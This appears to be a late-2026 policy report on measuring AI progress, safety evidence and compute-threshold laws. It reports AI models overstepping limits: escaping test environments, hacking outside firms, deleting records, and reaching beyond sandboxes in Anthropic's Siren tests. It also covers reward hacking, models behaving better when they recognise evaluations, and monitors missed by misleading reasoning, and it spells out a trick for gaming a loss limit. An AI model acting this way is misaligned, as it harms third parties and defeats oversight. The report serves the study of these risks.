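Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing, released Anthropic's own record, and agreed that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it does not reflect the effects of later training, developers can easily distort it, and the limit would push them towards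 a riskier way of building models.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the fullest account of his figures. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.279 in February 2025, Mythos Preview 0.250 in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 0.237 that November. Three unreleased Anthropic models scored 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own text and units, so the shapes of their loss curves can be compared but the values cannot.

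Anthropic's curve gets steeper too, but someone who saw only its released models could have missed the change. Loss in those models fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Loss in the unreleased models fell at a rate of about 0.05 a year, though over only three months. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as an unreleased model that Anthropic had had since August, so the public record was about three months behind the company's internal progress.

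#### What loss leaves out

Kaplan took his best evidence from OpenAI's record. The table compares loss with Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

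OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as writing that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The lack of an upper bound is a serious problem for a limit, because people who want to slow AI down need assurance that no model exceeds some level of ability.

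Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Using the 19 open models in his data, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%), so a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

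If the pace halved, AI would progress as much during a two-year safety project as it now does in one year. But Ivanov's data come from a period when no company faced a limit. If companies could not improve their pretraining, they would move money and staff to reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. He also doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies.

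#### How developers could distort the measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. Kaplan argues that loss is especially vulnerable to this. A developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product by changing how it adjusts the model in the last phase of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data.

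A developer could evade a limit on loss with a crude trick that doesn't permanently weaken the model. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.66 and the limit prohibits anything below 0.70. The developer alters the model so that it always gives about 4% of its probability to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Every correct token now gets 96% of its former probability, which adds −ln(0.96), or about 0.04, to the loss and brings it to the permitted 0.70. Afterwards the developer restores the original model by telling the software to ignore the meaningless token. An inspector would spot this trick, but Kaplan's examples look like ordinary engineering decisions.

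Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses nothing by making it worse. The capability index is harder to distort downwards, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, provided the developer is not deliberately sabotaging it. The two views are compatible, because loss may work well among companies that want an agreement to succeed but badly as a rule for a company that does not.

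#### What a limit would encourage

Kaplan's remaining objection, on safety grounds, is that companies unable to improve pretraining would take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a scoring mistake in even one can encourage reward hacking. The company has linked some recent misconduct by its models to such faulty tasks.

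He supported this with a comparison of four models that had gone through similar later training. In Anthropic's automated tests for bad behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Models with better pretraining therefore behaved better in these tests. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, and a comparison of four models from one company cannot support a firm conclusion.

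The strongest opposing evidence is OpenAI's finding about hidden reasoning. If better pretraining lets models think without writing anything down, it weakens the main way of supervising them. Kaplan acknowledged this but replied that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and he judged restricting pretraining alone to be the greater danger. Nobody has yet published an experiment that would settle the question, such as a comparison of two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and the other with heavy reinforcement learning.

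A limit would also leave companies free to look for better training methods while they waited, as Lorica notes. They could then make a sudden leap when the limit ended. For this reason, some supporters of slowing down would rather limit research than models. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield require a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds AI up. An auditor would have to judge what each large computing job was for. This is harder than reading a number, but companies would also find it harder to fake with a meaningless token.

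#### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measurements: how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitors in tests, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators. Kaplan also supports a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days before using a powerful new model in their own research.

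Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to report publicly on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects that these numbers would shift if companies coordinated to slow down. The shift might reflect a real slowdown, but a company could also reclassify its work, and outsiders would need evaluators to tell them which had happened.

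### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has already tried this kind of inspection. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and its own analyses of how much time AI saved. METR also interviewed staff.

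The estimate that the pace has doubled since October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, comes from this study. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained more than half of the acceleration, and found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

The width of the interval matters to anyone planning a two-year safety project. In those two years, AI would advance as much as it used to in about 31 months if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, 48 months if it is twice as fast, and 72 months if it is three times as fast. At the low end, the team would need to start somewhat earlier, while at the high end it would probably be designing safeguards for systems that no longer mattered.

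METR had access to unreleased models, and Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up on the capability index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He writes that with the public models alone, one could still have argued that there had been a single jump in April 2026 and no lasting change of pace. The result also surprised some experts, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

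Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR says it was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot verify METR's statement that it found none. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

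The study is stronger evidence than a company's own announcement because METR's researchers had seen the data and did not work for Anthropic. But it is weaker than a scientific paper, since other researchers could not repeat the analysis or check whether METR had misread an ambiguous chart.

OpenAI similarly reported on 18 November that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of the researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra credited conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for important ideas. These figures do not show how much faster the company's research moved as a whole, because if people still do the slow tasks, those tasks determine when a project finishes.

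### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's October report, which found no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation.

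But in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. Google DeepMind may have sped up between October and late November, or AI may have contributed a great deal while overall progress kept its usual pace because other sources of improvement were shrinking. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "self-improvement" more loosely than the October report used "speed-up". Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the data behind the index.

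The contrast with Anthropic also depends on how each study decided what caused the progress. A company that has more computers, more staff and better AI tools in the same year can attribute its progress to any of them. To separate their effects, a researcher would want to know what the company would have achieved without the tools, which nobody can observe directly. The claim that capabilities rose faster is therefore better supported than the claim that AI caused the rise.

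### What a government can rest on company figures

Companies have reasons to distort these figures, whether to look fast to investors or slow to regulators. Publishing them put OpenAI and Anthropic at some disadvantage, because competitors learned where they stood. That makes it less likely that either company invented its figures, but both could still have chosen tests that flattered them.

Outside checking can make a company's claim of faster research much stronger evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's research has sped up. The company would announce a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 40% of the time if it were not, because the news attracts investors. After the announcement, the official should think a speed-up 67% likely. If the need to satisfy outside evaluators cut that 40% to 10%, the same announcement should raise the figure to 89%.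 The unchecked announcement is enough to justify more spending on safety research, which is worthwhile even if a speed-up is unlikely. An official considering something as costly as a halt to training would want outside evaluators to check the claim.

The trend within one company is more reliable than a comparison between two. If OpenAI's test text is unusually easy, it is easy for all 13 models, so the change over time is still informative. A government can therefore make some use of the acceleration in OpenAI's loss even if it doesn't trust the absolute values. It should not use the acceleration to forecast ability, because, as 机器之心 reports from METR's analysis, the capability index did not speed up by anywhere near the same factor.

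Outside measurements offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested the method behind its index on simulated data and found that the method could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Real scores contain errors that a simulation may lack. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company that used its best models only internally could double its pace without moving the index.

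A government that wanted better figures could start by keeping a secret collection of texts, having an evaluator run each company's pretrained models on them, and reporting the loss per byte. Companies could then be compared even if they used different tokenizers, and they could not choose their own test. These figures would not show the effects of reinforcement learning, so the evaluator would have to test the finished models too. A government that limited itself to commercially available systems, as Whittlestone and Clark advised, would see neither the loss figures nor the strongest models.

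Governments could also ask for the evidence that METR had to leave out. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the whole Anthropic report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts was that competitors might learn from the removed material. That is a reason not to publish it, but officials could still read it in confidence, as drug regulators already do with trade secrets.

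## Safety tests, trials and incidents compared with the capability trend

Training loss, time horizons and capability indexes all measure what AI systems can do. Eckersley's case for safety research also assumes that more capable systems will do more harm unless safeguards improve, which cannot be tested with capability measurements. In 2026 testers and companies published more direct evidence, including simulated and real break-ins, a laboratory trial and counts of software flaws.

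The expected harm of one kind in a year is the product of three quantities:

H = N × p × d

Here *N* is the number of occasions on which an AI system could do the harm, *p* is the chance of harm on each occasion, and *d* is the average damage. *N* grows as more people use AI. Capability tends to raise *d*, because a more capable system can do more damage once something goes wrong. Capability can raise or lower *p*, because a more capable model succeeds at more attacks but may also be better at recognising what it should refuse. Risk can therefore fall while capability rises, if *p* shrinks by a larger factor than the product of *N* and *d* grows.

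### Simulated attacks on company networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI has built progressively harder tests since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company network with weak defences.

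AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. A security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

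| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

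AISI was surprised even though it had its own capability trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute first estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have grown about 2.8-fold between April and November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody could have worked out from that growth that models would go from beating a weakly defended network to beating a hardened one, because only an attempt on a hardened network could establish that.

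The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse to help with hacking. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore warns that the result does not mean a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company's network.

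Zero Energy's lack of a security team may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. The success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. In evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Zero Energy thus tested the skills that had improved and put little weight on evasion, which had barely changed. Irregular concluded that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

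Twelve successes in 12 runs also leave some doubt about the true success rate, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12. The larger uncertainty is that every run used the same network, and another company's defences might fail sooner or not at all.

### Real systems breached during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*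 (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The four Anthropic incidents involved seven test runs. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

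AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These cases support one part of the argument from capability to risk, that greater capability raises *d*. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a model that could not sustain an attack for that long would probably have done less damage through the same open connection.

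Most of the disclosures came between July and September because that is when companies started to look, so they do not show that incidents are becoming more frequent. They also do not provide a usable rate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, found in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure is about one in five. Anthropic's search covered many models and tasks, including runs that may never have connected to the internet, while AISI's covered one model with open internet access. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

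Anthropic also repeated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so the decline does not reflect a loss of skill. By contrast, AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Capability rose at both companies, but the tendency to misbehave fell at one and rose at the other, so an official could not have inferred from the capability trend alone whether *p* had risen or fallen.

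Incident reports also need careful reading, because the first explanation may be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the network was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A government that acted on the July account would have told companies to check their network settings, but the later account is also a reason to change how they train models.

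The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its formal estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that the disclosures had created. At the same time, it still described the model's effect on the pace of the company's research as in line with current trends.

### Leaving a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of what its models do when a flaw in the sandbox would let them out. The testers give each model a routine task and leave something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) adds that the test has 26 kinds of faulty sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress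 urgency but never permit the model to leave. Anthropic runs the test without its products' safeguards.

Anthropic's models provide the clearest case of a dangerous tendency falling while the relevant ability rose. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models became better at finding security flaws over the same period.

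The improvement looks smaller if we count every scenario in which a model reached outside the sandbox or tried to. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 still did so in 21% to 32% of scenarios, though they mostly went no further. The rate at which models used outside resources without a reasonable justification was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. A bank that considered any probe beyond the boundary a security breach would still find these models alarming.

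A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer cases. The rate fell from 39% to 3.1%, a factor of nearly 13, so if companies ran 13 times as many agents in faulty sandboxes, agents would use something they shouldn't about as many times as before. Each case could also do more damage because the agents would be more capable. Anthropic cautions against reading the rates as probabilities for real use, since it designed the scenarios to be tempting. The results are also harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this suspicion changes their behaviour.

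### Novices in a biology laboratory

Companies have worried for some time that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone, and recorded who completed a core set of tasks.

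In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% (five people) of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the trial is much better evidence about what AI adds than a model's exam score. But so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The participants were novices, so the result does not apply to trained biologists.

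The trial used models from mid-2025, which were about 17 months old by December 2026. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would double nearly five times in that period. The measure mostly covers software tasks, and models' ability to help with laboratory work may have improved more slowly. Even so, someone would need to repeat the trial with current models before its results could reassure anyone about them.

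Anthropic's more recent evidence points to greater ability, but its design is weaker because graders estimated what people would have done without AI, whereas Hong and colleagues observed it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

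Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with developing novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that this kind of exercise would detect a sudden change before it happened. He also wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing the threshold.

### Software flaws found and exploited

By mid-November 2026, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

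AI seems to have made flaws much easier to find, while the share that attackers exploit has not changed. That unchanged share is compatible with a large increase in harm, because if the total number of flaws doubles, so does the number exploited. If 1.4% of 100,000 flaws were exploited, attackers used about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025, when the total was below 50,000.

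It doesn't prove an increase either. A recorded flaw existed before anyone recorded it, and finding one makes people safer if the software's maintainers fix it before attackers use it. Attackers may still exploit the flaws found this autumn, which would raise the share for 2026. Neither figure includes flaws that attackers exploit without anyone noticing. The percentage also gives the same weight to a flaw that let one thief into one office as to a flaw that shut down a hospital group.

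How quickly people fix flaws would be more informative for policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public record of flaws found with AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the record showing it. Even so, a government worried about this backlog could do more by funding maintainers than by following the capability trend more closely.

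### Whether safety research works

The case for funding safety research depends on whether the research produces better safeguards. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) is among the more encouraging results because it compares kinds of training experimentally. The researchers trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On one test of fictional dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though advising someone is very different from facing a dilemma itself. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

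Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A regulator who saw only the score could not have told this model from one that had really improved. The study supports the case for research on which methods carry over to new situations, and for officials keeping some of their tests secret.

Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was the judgment of people who work closely with the models, not a measured failure rate. It is consistent with the May study, which found some methods that generalised well and some that did not. But the successes in that study came from one fictional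 test of older models, which is limited evidence to weigh against the team's experience.

Other evidence is similarly mixed. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from the training. This is better evidence of causation than the improvement on the sandbox test, which Anthropic cannot fully explain. But its pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

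Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Fable 5's anti-hacking filters would have blocked all three. A newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious one, the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in its tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Whether this made the public safer depends on how much the model's skill increased at the same time. A rough estimate of the risk is the chance that a request gets through multiplied by the chance that the model then succeeds.

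| Target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's simulated network attacks | 41% × 94% = 39% | 8.5% × 100% = 8.5% |
| AISI's Zero Energy range | 41% × 0% = 0% | 8.5% × 100% = 8.5% |

The danger fell by more than three-quarters on the easier targets, where better refusals outweighed the extra skill, but rose from zero on the hard one. The percentages are only illustrative because the figures come from separate tests under different conditions, though the direction of each change is informative. Safeguards can improve quickly and still leave well-defended organisations worse off.

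Persistent attackers would do better than the table suggests. If each of eight requests had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about half the time. OpenAI tries to prevent this by monitoring accounts across conversations, but it cannot do so for models whose weights anyone can download and run. AISI found that two such models performed about as well at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

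### Which evidence should weigh more

Direct evidence should weigh more than the capability trend in choosing which research topics to fund. The trend is a reason to start early, but it cannot distinguish a promising line of work from a failed one, as the incidents and training experiments can. This evidence supports work on alignment methods that carry over to new situations and on monitors that a model's reasoning cannot mislead. Better sandbox results are not a reason to cut the budget while Anthropic remains unsure what caused them.

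The trend should count for more in deciding when to prepare. An agency that waits for real incidents will start too late, and a careful trial may describe models that are more than a year old by the time anyone relies on it. Direct tests are still useful as a starting point. AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models that beat Zero Energy, in late September 2026. Counting from then, if open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one that can beat a similar network might appear between about January and April 2027. That estimate also assumes that developers don't remove hacking material from the training data. Such a model could arrive without much warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

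A legal trigger should rest on a test of the dangerous ability itself, because a general score could easily set the threshold in the wrong place. Irregular's short tasks showed only small differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while Zero Energy separated them completely. A rate of misbehaviour would also make a poor trigger, because a developer could get below the legal limit by adding a few sentences to the instructions, and a customer could later delete them. In the sandbox test, the models made 68% to 96% fewer attempts to reach outside when they were told what the boundaries were and asked to stop and report if they hit one.

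A regulator deciding about a particular product should rely almost entirely on direct evidence. It needs tests of the version customers will use, with its safeguards on, and reports of what goes wrong after release. The Zero Energy result would overstate the public model's danger, because AISI had switched the safeguards off, and a refusal rate from the company's own tests might understate it. The capability trend would mainly help the regulator decide how often to test again. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, and the rate of unjustified use of outside resources fell by a factor of at least eight between them. Even annual tests could therefore be badly out of date.

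## Laws and company rules that depend on a measure

The first laws on advanced AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, rather than a test of dangerous ability. Engineers count this computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total before training starts by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of tokens in the training text, and by six. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

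| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Who can change the trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | European Commission, without a new law | In force, with penalties since August |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish transparency reports and safety frameworks, report incidents | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department | In force |
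| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | Publish safety protocols, report incidents | The legislature | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety test results to the government | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |

### The European threshold

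The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if they pose what it calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a shortcut for finding capable models, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

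Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the threshold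 within months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also fine them €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can make a company withdraw a model, though the European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". Detailed rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, let the Commission ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have and tell the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which should help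 to keep its tests secret. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission's first prominent case arose from incidents in which agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other firms. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, then began an inquiry into both companies. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

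*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins, which happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. This exemption seems most likely to apply to the unreleased research model in one of Anthropic's incidents. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. Changing the compute threshold would not settle the dispute.

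### The American rules

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, every such developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest obligations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists written governance frameworks and reports of safety incidents among the requirements.

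California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The review is meant to keep the definitions in line with federal and international usage, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The firm adds that SB 53 addresses possible future risks from smaller systems and recommends that later safety laws not rely on computing power alone. California's legislators therefore adopted the computing threshold while expecting it to become inadequate.

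New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It closely tracks California's law in many respects, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. One difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the law. The law's main requirement is that large developers establish and publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

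The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order did not itself repeal any state law.

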